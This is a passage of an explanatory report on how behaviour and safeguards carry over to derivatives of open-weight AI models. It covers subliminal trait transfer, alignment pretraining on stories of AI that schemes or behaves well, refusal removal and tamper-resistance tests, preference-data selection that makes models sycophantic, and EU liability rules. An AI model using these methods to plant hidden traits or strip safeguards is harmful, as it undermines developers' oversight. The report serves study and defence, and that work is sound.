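Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. In the Pythia experiments that varied initial weights and data order, every student showed the teacher's preference more than its control did, and starting from the teacher's initial weights gave no consistent advantage. The preference also passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3.

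This result is easier to explain than the one with numbers. A student trained on the teacher's full list of probabilities learns from the higher probability the teacher gives "bear", even when the text never mentions an animal. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing 43 animal-name tokens sharply reduced transfer. Some transfer remained when teacher and student came from the same model, but almost none remained from the smaller Pythia to the larger one. An operator who distils from probabilities therefore cannot rely on filtering the text alone, whether or not the models share a base.

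### Competing explanations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a steering vector. A prompt about loving cats shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction. That shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and the easiest way for a student with the same weights to reproduce those numbers is to learn the same shift. Removing the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer, and adding it without any prompt produced transfer.

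This explains why some traits pass and others don't. Across 16 animals in Qwen 2.5 7B, the more a vector could make the original model favour an animal, the more the student came to favour it (a correlation of 0.75). For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, the vector had no effect and the preference didn't transfer at all. The same mechanism could also explain why transfer between models is weak, since each model turns the shift into numbers in its own way. Steering OLMo 3 towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers written by a Qwen teacher with that trait.

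Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, ask why a model's liking for cats should affect the numbers it generates. They argue that the link comes from accidental connections in the weights, which a student can decode only if it has the same ones, rather than from meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should drown out meaningful associations and add accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B. But noise might also make a model's preferences easier to change by any training, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that accidental connections drive the effect in ordinary models.

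The two explanations are partly compatible, because one describes what the student learns and the other how the data carry it, but they conflict over prompted teachers. Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitated a steering vector only if the researchers had used one to create the teacher's preference. Their comparison used a vector taken from requests to describe an animal, whereas Blank and colleagues took theirs from the prompt about loving the animal. This difference could explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because Hadley and Gultepe also trained a vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers and got no reliable transfer. Amjith and colleagues, who also used prompted teachers, found more support for the steering-vector explanation. When they added a student's average change in activations to the original model, it shifted towards the student's trait even further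 than the student had.

Neither account predicted Tang and colleagues' transfer between unlike models. How often the teacher used each number may be a simpler, partial explanation. When Tang and colleagues replaced a Pythia teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer within the same model remained, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo. If separately pretrained models share a few associations between numbers and words, frequencies alone could carry a weak preference between them. Zhao and Zhong found similar groups of related traits in five different models, which also suggests some shared structure, since a purely accidental link between traits and numbers would not obviously produce this pattern.

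Nief and colleagues regard trait transfer as a by-product of low-rank adapters. In their tests, transfer peaked at a medium adapter size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full training. Tang and colleagues did find it, so adapters aren't necessary, but they used a very small Pythia model and had to search for suitable settings. It is unclear how often full training would produce transfer in a larger model.

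### From number lists to products

The models in these experiments are small, apart from the GPT models. Tang and colleagues got most of their detailed evidence from a network with 160 million parameters, and the other language-model studies used open models with 2 to 8 billion. Tang and colleagues' strongest results between different Pythia models often required so much training on numbers that the students became worse at ordinary language. Small models may also pass on a preference in a simpler way than large ones do. If the preference is carried by how often each number appears, shuffling the numbers should make little difference, but Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano.

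The traits are simple, mostly favourite animals and colours. Cloud and colleagues reported that misaligned behaviour could also pass through generated training data, but Yanagisawa and colleagues couldn't reliably reproduce that in smaller models.

The effect can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves, using Qwen's default prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. The student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Changing the prompt to rename the product could therefore remove most of the acquired preference, and might weaken a trained character in the same way.

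Inherited traits may be easier to detect in a student's weights than in its training data. Amjith and colleagues worked out which words the change in each student's weights made more likely, and could identify nearly every student's trait from them. But each student had trained only on numbers generated by a single teacher. Minder and colleagues' work on narrow fine-tuning suggests that mixing in ordinary text, as an operator usually would, makes the traces in the weights fainter.

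Data that an operator might really use can carry traits between unrelated models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines a method for choosing pairs from an existing preference dataset. The method scores each pair by how much a prompt describing a trait increases a teacher's preference for the chosen reply:

```
score = log-odds of the chosen over the rejected reply, with the trait prompt
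        − the same log-odds without the trait prompt
```

DPO on the selected pairs made every student model tested more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the prompt. The teacher wrote none of the replies, so an operator that lets another model filter its preference data could pass such traits to its own model even if people wrote all the data. However, the experimenters selected the pairs to have this effect, and an ordinary quality filter might not have it.

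None of these studies tests a derivative that a company has deployed, so they don't show how much of a product's character comes from generated training data. A useful test would train two derivatives of one chat model on equal amounts of ordinary, filtered customer-service text. One would get text from a third derivative of that model with a known habit, and the other from an unrelated model with the same habit. If the first acquired more of the habit, shared ancestry would matter under realistic conditions as well as with lists of numbers.

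## What a developer can build into a base model before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but it could not have done the same with GPT-OSS-120B, which had more than three million downloads a month at the time of the paper. So before release, a developer has to build in whatever it wants every derivative to have and remove whatever it wants them to lack.

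A developer can try to instil a disposition, such as honesty towards the people overseeing the model, or to withhold a capability, such as knowledge of dangerous biology. An operator may need only a few examples to change a disposition, because the model already knows how to behave differently, but would have to teach the model any knowledge it lacks. Refusals are dispositions, and anyone with an open model's weights can remove them easily, as the International AI Safety Report 2026 also notes. Developers usually add refusals in post-training, so several teams have tried to instil good conduct earlier in training.

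### Pretraining on stories about AI

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on this writing might learn that AI behaves this way, and do the same when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying only the text about AI in their training data.

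Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model had the ordinary data. For another, the team removed documents that matched a long list of AI-related terms, about 9% of the pretraining text. Two more had the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, that made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in them for the other.

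The test had 4,174 short scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The team wrote synthetic documents about 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would extend to them. All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations and 260,000 preference pairs. The last column of the table shows the results when the finished models had a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless.

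| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices before post-training | Same, on held-back scenarios | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The stories of aligned AI had a large effect, and most of it remained after post-training. Before post-training, the odds of a misaligned choice were about eight times as high for the ordinary model as for the one trained on these stories. Afterwards they were about five times as high. Both models had the same post-training, so this is good evidence that pretraining can affect a disposition in the finished assistant.

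The result for the model trained on stories of misaligned AI is harder to explain. That model started out slightly worse than the ordinary model and ended up clearly better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. However, part of the improvement came before post-training. The model's misaligned choices fell sharply early in midtraining, even though it was still being trained on the same kind of story, and the team has no clear explanation for this. The team did only one pretraining run for each kind of data, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

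The ordinary model is also a weak baseline. The team gave the same test to existing chat models of about the same size. With the same system prompt, Ai2's OLMo-2 7B made misaligned choices 7.7% of the time and OLMo-3 7B 13.3%. Those models had more training of other kinds, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a developer can reach a rate of about 9% without writing millions of stories about AI.

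The disposition seems to have been fairly narrow, since the stories hardly changed the models' scores on the Big Five personality traits. Fiction with a kinder message, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than documents about the kinds of situation in the test. Adding the main documents throughout pretraining lowered the finished model's average score on ability tests from 49% to 45%.

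### Adding the documents late

A developer may not want to repeat a whole pretraining run to try a new set of documents. Tice and colleagues therefore trained other versions with the stories of aligned AI included only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens added afterward.

| When the model read the stories | Synthetic tokens | Misaligned choices before post-training | After, with the system prompt | After, without it |
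|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 9% | 13% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 14% | 24% |
| Final billion tokens only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 9% | 15% |
| Never | 0 | 45% | 34% | 35% |

Adding the synthetic stories only in the final billion tokens worked almost as well as the full treatment, with at most a tenth as many synthetic tokens. But the models trained on the stories late lost more of their improvement in post-training, so a developer that tested only the base model would overestimate how much of it would last.

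Stories of misaligned AI made the model more misaligned, as expected, when they came late in training. A model trained on them in the final billion tokens made misaligned choices 74% of the time before post-training. After post-training, with the system prompt, it did so 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The puzzling improvement therefore appeared only in the model trained on such stories from the start.

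Tice and colleagues also continued training the finished models on 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, as an operator might. The models' rates of misaligned choices stayed about where post-training had left them, and the team found no sign of the elasticity that Ji and colleagues had described. This is encouraging, but the ordinary model's rate hardly changed either, so the result doesn't show that pretraining makes a disposition unusually durable. The test was also mild, because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining, and the Python exercises came from OLMo 3's post-training data, the source of much of their own post-training.

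In a harsher test, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became misaligned on unrelated questions, and none of the four kinds of pretraining data protected them consistently. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* had more success with documents written for this problem. Stories in which AI systems behave well may give a model a good default without limiting what it infers from an operator's bad examples.

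### Larger models and conflicting examples

Tice and colleagues' models were all small by current standards and were trained on less than a fiftieth as much text as Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a partial replication on a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' stories about aligned AI, another on the same amount of their stories about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and coding, without any safety training.

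On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. Most tests using ordinary conversations showed little difference between the version trained on stories about aligned AI and the one trained on stories about misaligned AI. Both generally did at least as well as the version trained on neither, and on one test the version trained on misaligned AI did better than the one trained on aligned AI. When the models worked on their own with tools, their average scores did not differ significantly.

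OpenAI suggests, as one explanation, that the documents made alignment more prominent to the model, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. That would also help explain why Tice and colleagues' misalignment stories led to a better finished model. The replication used one narrow dataset late in training, so other kinds of document, or earlier exposure, might still work. But its result weakens the case that stories about good behaviour give a capable model a generally good character.

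Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied what happens when later training conflicts with earlier training. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter's rules for sharing work fairly, and others on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments that were correct by both standards, and tested them on voyages where the two standards required different crews.

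After training on 190 million tokens of charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. A model trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and 164 examples that favoured the charter reduced this to 46%.

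This is less strange than it seems from the token counts, because on the Bayesian view of fine-tuning, the 8,028 examples that fit both standards don't favour either. The other 164 are the only evidence about which standard the trainer wants. The odds of following the charter fell from 9:1 to about 0.15:1, a factor of 60. Spread evenly over the 164 examples, that is only about 2.5% per example.

The altered model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before, so a developer that only asked a derivative about its values would have missed the change. The documents also had less effect when the team replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In a version of Gemma 4 that answered without reasoning first, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning.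 Versions that did reason sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the cheapest crew.

Training on documents also only partly taught models the rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on assignments that used five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about them, and 19% of the time if it hadn't. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the team removed worked examples of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions. Most of the experiments used a single seed and one invented task. Large developers may also have better methods than those published.

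Anthropic has reported a better result for Model Spec midtraining, which trains a model on documents about how it should behave before showing it examples. Models first trained on 41 million tokens of these documents misbehaved less in tests of independent work than models trained on the examples alone. This held at every amount of example data tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The documents and examples supported each other in that experiment, as they did in Kutasov and colleagues' work with Claude.

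The results are consistent with each other if early documents mainly affect what a model learns from later ambiguous examples. In that case, an operator whose data contains nothing about honesty would mostly preserve the developer's work, but one whose data rewards cutting corners, even occasionally, could accidentally undo it.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes a much larger intervention, which adds first-person reflections based on a written constitution to about 10% of pretraining documents, in the hope that values present from the start will last longer. A final round of dialogues then ties the resulting persona to the assistant. An operator starting from the base model would have to do that last step itself and could just as easily choose a different persona.

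### Withholding hazardous knowledge

A developer can also leave material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from web text, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might be related. In one version, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents from midtraining and restored those it judged harmless. The strictest version removed everything the list flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

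The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but much worse on questions the team used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous expertise. They scored close to chance on those questions when they had to rate each answer separately instead of comparing a list of options.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested tamper resistance, a model's ability to keep a safeguard when someone alters its weights. They fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The models improved on that subject but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards added in post-training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

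The results for ordinary fine-tuning matter more to most operators. When the team trained the models on unrelated encyclopedia text, the best post-training safeguards they tried soon stopped working, but the filtered models gained none of the knowledge that filtering had kept out. Filtering therefore protects against an operator removing a safeguard by accident.

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the same kind of question. Safeguards added in post-training helped, but no combination the team tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

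In an online discussion of the work that O'Brien started, one commenter raised the more basic objection that a capable enough model might reconstruct the missing knowledge from general science, and that only removing its broader scientific knowledge or reasoning ability would prevent this. Experiments on models with 6.9 billion parameters can't rule this out, and the objection grows stronger as models improve.

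OpenAI had less success with GPT-OSS. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in the model's pretraining. GPT-OSS still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. O'Brien finds this hard to reconcile with his team's results and with a similar positive result from Anthropic. One likely reason is that halving is much weaker than removal, since a model trained on half as many documents about a subject can still learn most of the facts in them.

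None of this work shows that filtering can control character in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues note that other teams' models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a developer can filter out precise facts by removing the small number of documents they come from, but that tendencies such as rudeness or compliance don't depend on precise knowledge. A model may even need to read about bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. Casper and colleagues similarly read the evidence as showing that filtering lasts when it covers a whole scientific field but not when it targets simple tendencies.

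Tice and colleagues' filtered model is a partial exception, though post-training erased more than half of its advantage over the ordinary model. Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones.

### Whether filtering really resists tampering

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the claim that filtering makes a model slow to relearn. They argue that the speed of relearning depends on a model's parameterisation, the particular weights that produce its behaviour, as well as on what it knows. Two models with different weights can give identical answers to every prompt and still learn at different speeds.

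A small example from the paper shows why missing information guarantees nothing about speed. Suppose *x* is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is always *x*, and the model's output is *a*·*x*. A developer releases it with *a* set to 0. The output is then always 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer. The error and the direction of training are

```
error         = ½ · (a − 1)²
slope at a=0  = −1
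one step      : a = 0 − 1 · (−1) = 1
```

After one training step of size 1, the model is right every time. Before that step it had no information about the answer, but its structure made the answer easy to learn. Similarly, a real model that was never trained on a dangerous subject may have learned enough general science to learn that subject quickly.

Rosati and colleagues then rewrote the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' models in ways that did not change the models' answers, and fine-tuned the models on hazardous-knowledge questions for 293 steps.

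| Model | Accuracy on questions used in training | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the questions it had trained on. In the last row, the unfiltered model came to look tamper-resistant although nobody had removed any of its training data, so slow recovery in a test is weak evidence that knowledge is missing. A developer can't rely on rewriting the weights for protection, since an attacker could rewrite them again.

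A model can memorise the questions it trains on, so new questions are a better measure of restored knowledge. On new questions, the rewriting closed about 60% of the gap, leaving the filtered model six points behind. Each figure averages three runs that typically varied by two to five points, so the remaining gap may not be real. The training was also much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen over that many steps.

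The paper at one point describes the original resistance as an artefact of parameterisation, but its discussion makes the more modest claim that missing information can't certify resistance and that filtering may still be useful. The evidence supports the modest claim. A filtered model starts out knowing less, and an attacker still has to find good material to teach it from, which O'Brien and colleagues think could be the harder part. But a developer can no longer cite the 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum.

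### Testing modified versions before release

If no safeguard is certain to last, a developer can still test how its model behaves without them. Wallace and colleagues note that reports on earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That test doesn't cover the version a determined attacker would use, with the safeguards removed.

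Before releasing GPT-OSS in August 2025, OpenAI trained one version of it to comply with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero with little loss of ability. It trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The team imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

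OpenAI compared the results with its "High" threshold, which for biology means giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers concluded the modified versions did not reach this level in either field. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified model scored one point higher than the company's o3 on one test and lower on the rest. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the unmodified GPT-OSS.

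This kind of test can show that a release adds little to what attackers could already do. If anything, the comparison was unfavourable to GPT-OSS, because the team didn't give the other open models the same extra training. But the test can't set a permanent limit on what attackers could do with the model. O'Brien and colleagues say of their own experiments that a failed attack gives only a lower bound on what a better one might achieve. Training methods and outside tools have improved since August 2025, and the released weights haven't changed.

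It is unclear how widely other developers have adopted the practice. The practice is expensive, and it is easier for a company that already has the staff and equipment for large-scale reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's test measured capability, and the near-total loss of refusals was more a step in the procedure than a finding. To test character in a similar way, developers could fine-tune the model on several kinds of ordinary business data, such as customer-service conversations, code and translated documents, and measure its honesty, refusals and political answers before and after. Some of the data should include a few examples that conflict with the intended character, since Baines and colleagues needed only 164 to reverse a preference. Developers could run a modest version cheaply, because it would need no dangerous data and far less training than OpenAI assumed an attacker could afford.

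## What a developer can promise about models other people build

A developer that has tested modified versions of its model still has to decide what to tell the companies that will build on it. "Our model is honest" could mean any of four things, each needing different evidence: that the released weights did well on a test, that most adapted versions do well too, that no derivative can ever be dishonest, or that operators have agreed to keep theirs honest.

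| Kind of promise | A sentence that could be true | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the released checkpoint | "With no system prompt, the weights we published on 3 March declined 188 of the 200 requests in the attached test." | The test, the settings and the exact weights, so that others can repeat it |
| A measured tendency across specified adaptations | "We fine-tuned the checkpoint on 60 datasets drawn at random from those our customer-service clients sent us this year. None of the 60 derivatives told our testers that it was human." | A defined population, a random sample and a fixed standard for passing |
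| A claim about every possible derivative | "Any derivative that keeps our tokenizer will split a text into the same tokens as the original." | A proof, or a mechanical reason why there can be no exception |
| A contractual duty on operators | "Companies that use our fine-tuning service agree to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and we may close the account of any that do not." | A binding agreement, a way to detect breaches and a remedy |

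Facts about the checkpoint are the easiest to establish, but they may no longer describe the product once an operator trains the model further or even renames it.

Claims about every derivative are usually safe only when they concern something that training doesn't change, such as the tokenizer. Anyone with the weights can train a model on whatever replies they like, so a single hostile operator can make a universal claim about honesty or refusals false.

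The reward formula gives a bound that holds for every derivative in a restricted class. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the factor exp(r/β) is at most exp(1/β), and Z is at least 1, so training can't multiply the probability of any reply by more than exp(1/β). With β at 1, a reply that the checkpoint gives once in a million times could rise to at most about 2.7 in a million. But the bound holds only if training ends exactly where the formula predicts, and real training often doesn't. An operator with the weights can also choose a much smaller β, which loosens the bound.

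### What 60 clean derivatives show

Most useful promises about character will be measured tendencies, and their strength depends on the sample. Suppose a fraction *p* of the derivatives in some population would fail a test. If the developer draws 60 at random, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 60 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

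```
(1 − p)^60 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049
```

If more than about 5% of the derivatives would fail, the chance of finding no failures in a sample of 60 would be less than 1 in 20. A developer who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. In a population of 10,000 derivatives, that still allows nearly 490 failures. Lowering the bound to 1% takes a sample of 299 with no failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. A single failure in the sample of 60 would raise the bound to about 7.7%.

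The calculation assumes that the 60 derivatives are independent. If they came from six operators who each used similar data ten times, the sample may provide little more information than six independent derivatives would, and six clean results give an upper bound of 39%.

"Failure" here means failing the test, and a derivative that passes may still misbehave later. One that misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000 will pass a test of 100 conversations about 90% of the time. The developer should therefore report both how many derivatives it tested and how many conversations it held with each.

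The bound applies only to operators in the population that was sampled. A bound based on customer-service datasets doesn't cover a company that trains the model for companionship or trading. It also doesn't cover anyone trying to cause the failure, because they would choose their data for that purpose. A random sample of ordinary business data might never include a set like the one Baines and colleagues used to reverse a preference.

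### Hosted fine-tuning and open weights

A developer can draw a representative sample of derivatives only if it knows what operators are doing. With hosted fine-tuning, the operator uploads data, and the developer trains and runs the derivative on its own servers. With open weights, the developer sees mainly the derivatives that people choose to publish, which may not resemble the rest.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) gives the fullest recent account of the difference. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops the GLM models and has a commercial interest in how governments treat open releases.

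| What the developer wants to do | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screen training data | It can reject a dataset before training | It never sees the data |
| Monitor use | It can look for patterns of abuse and trace them to an account | It can watch only public copies and other indirect signs |
| Correct a flaw | It can update the model for every customer | Each operator decides whether to install the update |
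| Withdraw the model | It can close an account or shut the model down | Existing copies keep working |
| Mark text as AI-generated | It can add a watermark as the model runs | Operators can remove the watermark |

A developer that hosts every derivative of its model can also make a stronger promise than any open-weight developer can. It can test each derivative before switching it on and refuse to serve those that fail, so it could truthfully say that every derivative on its service passed a particular test on a particular date.

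These controls have limits. Tse and colleagues note that customers have used hosted fine-tuning to override a model's safeguards, and that a hosting developer sees little of how its customers use the model's replies. Screening can also miss data that looks harmless but has harmful effects. Training on ordinary instructions can weaken a model's refusals, and training on lists of numbers can give it a preference.

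A developer can also take intermediate steps, such as giving vetted researchers access first or releasing the weights only to approved users. With GLM-5.3, selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer can stop a staged release like this at any point before publishing the weights. Some developers also publish, alongside the weights, a guard model that screens prompts and replies. Anyone can switch the guard model off, but it still helps operators who want to avoid accidents.

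### Who answers for a modified model in the EU

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) do.

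The European Commission (2025) considers a modifier to be the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As a rough test, it compares computing:

```
computing used for the modification  >  ⅓ · computing used to train the original
```

If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10^25 arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model.

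When an operator retrains all the weights, the computing it uses is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens, so an operator would have to train it on more than about 10 trillion to pass the threshold. Nous Research used 56 billion tokens for each Hermes 4 model, about 0.6% of that threshold. Cursor may be well over it. Its executive Lee Robinson's estimate for Composer 2 implies that Cursor used three times as much computing as the original training, or nine times the threshold, if he counted computing the way the guidelines do.

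The threshold is a poor measure of changes in character. Nous's training greatly changed what its models refuse, and much smaller datasets have made models broadly misaligned. The European Commission chose the threshold because it expects that amount of training to change a model significantly, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. An operator can therefore replace most of an assistant's character without becoming the model's provider.

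The operator may still have other duties. A company that builds a model into a product and sells it in the EU can be the provider of that AI system, a role with its own rules. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that responsibility can also shift when someone modifies a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, regardless of how much computing the modification takes.

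An operator that becomes a model's provider by modifying it has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, though, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the operator must assess and reduce that risk. A developer can also shift responsibility by clearly excluding the EU from the places where others may distribute or use its model. If a company still sells a product in the EU that contains the model, that company counts as the model's provider.

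In its answers to common questions, the European Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large pretraining run as one model. A base model and its developer's chat version are therefore legally the same model, although a derivative may inherit very different refusals depending on which one it is built on. Under the guidelines, when a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, who counts as having modified it may depend partly on who controls the weights. A developer that keeps the weights may therefore remain answerable for changes its customers requested.

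The rule on modifiers seems to have survived the 2026 changes. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments that took effect in July, describes later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create fake nude images, but no new test for modified models. The main change is in enforcement. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

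The threshold could change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) says the Commission plans to review the Act's computing thresholds in 2026, and the fixed number for models with systemic risk is a third of one of those thresholds. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

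None of this settles who pays when a modified model harms someone. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question.

### What open-weight licences require

The licence is the main contract between an open-weight developer and the operators who use its model. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and OpenAI released GPT-OSS under Apache 2.0, two standard software licences. Both allow operators to modify the model and sell the result, and neither restricts what they may use it for. Operators must keep the copyright notices, and Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they have changed. Under both licences, the developer provides the model without a warranty and disclaims liability for damage.

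Meta's Llama 3.1 licence is stricter. Besides the rule about starting a derivative's name with "Llama", it requires operators to display "Built with Llama" and follow a policy that forbids military use, among others. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need a separate licence. Meta gives no warranty and limits its liability, and an operator must cover Meta's costs if a third party makes a claim over the operator's use of the model.

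All three licences therefore leave the operator with most of the risk. None promises that the model's refusals or honesty will survive fine-tuning.

A use restriction is also hard to enforce once the weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. Tse and colleagues point out that restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a derivative to a model-sharing site, so the next operator may never learn of them.

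A developer can lose an exemption under the AI Act by putting restrictions in its model's licence. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to give technical documentation to the authorities or to operators who build on the models. An operator may therefore be entitled to less information about an open model than about a closed one. The European Commission says that a licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users, as Llama 3.1's does. Narrow safety restrictions are acceptable if they are proportionate and don't discriminate.

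### What lineage tracing can show

A naming rule or a use restriction does little if nobody can tell which model a product was built on. Researchers are developing ways to look for evidence of a model's origin in its behaviour.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, gave 305 models the same 600 questions. They used another network to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, joined the lists for each model, and compressed the result into a short vector with a fixed random projection. They call this vector the model's DNA. By their definition, the distance between two models' DNA must follow the difference in their behaviour within fixed limits:

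```
c1 · difference in behaviour  ≤  distance between DNA  ≤  c2 · difference in behaviour
```

Here c1 and c2 are positive constants, with c2 the larger. The team proved that such vectors exist for any finite set of models, though they must be longer if c1 and c2 are close together. Since a small amount of fine-tuning usually changes a model's behaviour only a little, a derivative's DNA should stay close to its parent's. The method also works on models whose weights aren't public, and it revealed undocumented relationships.

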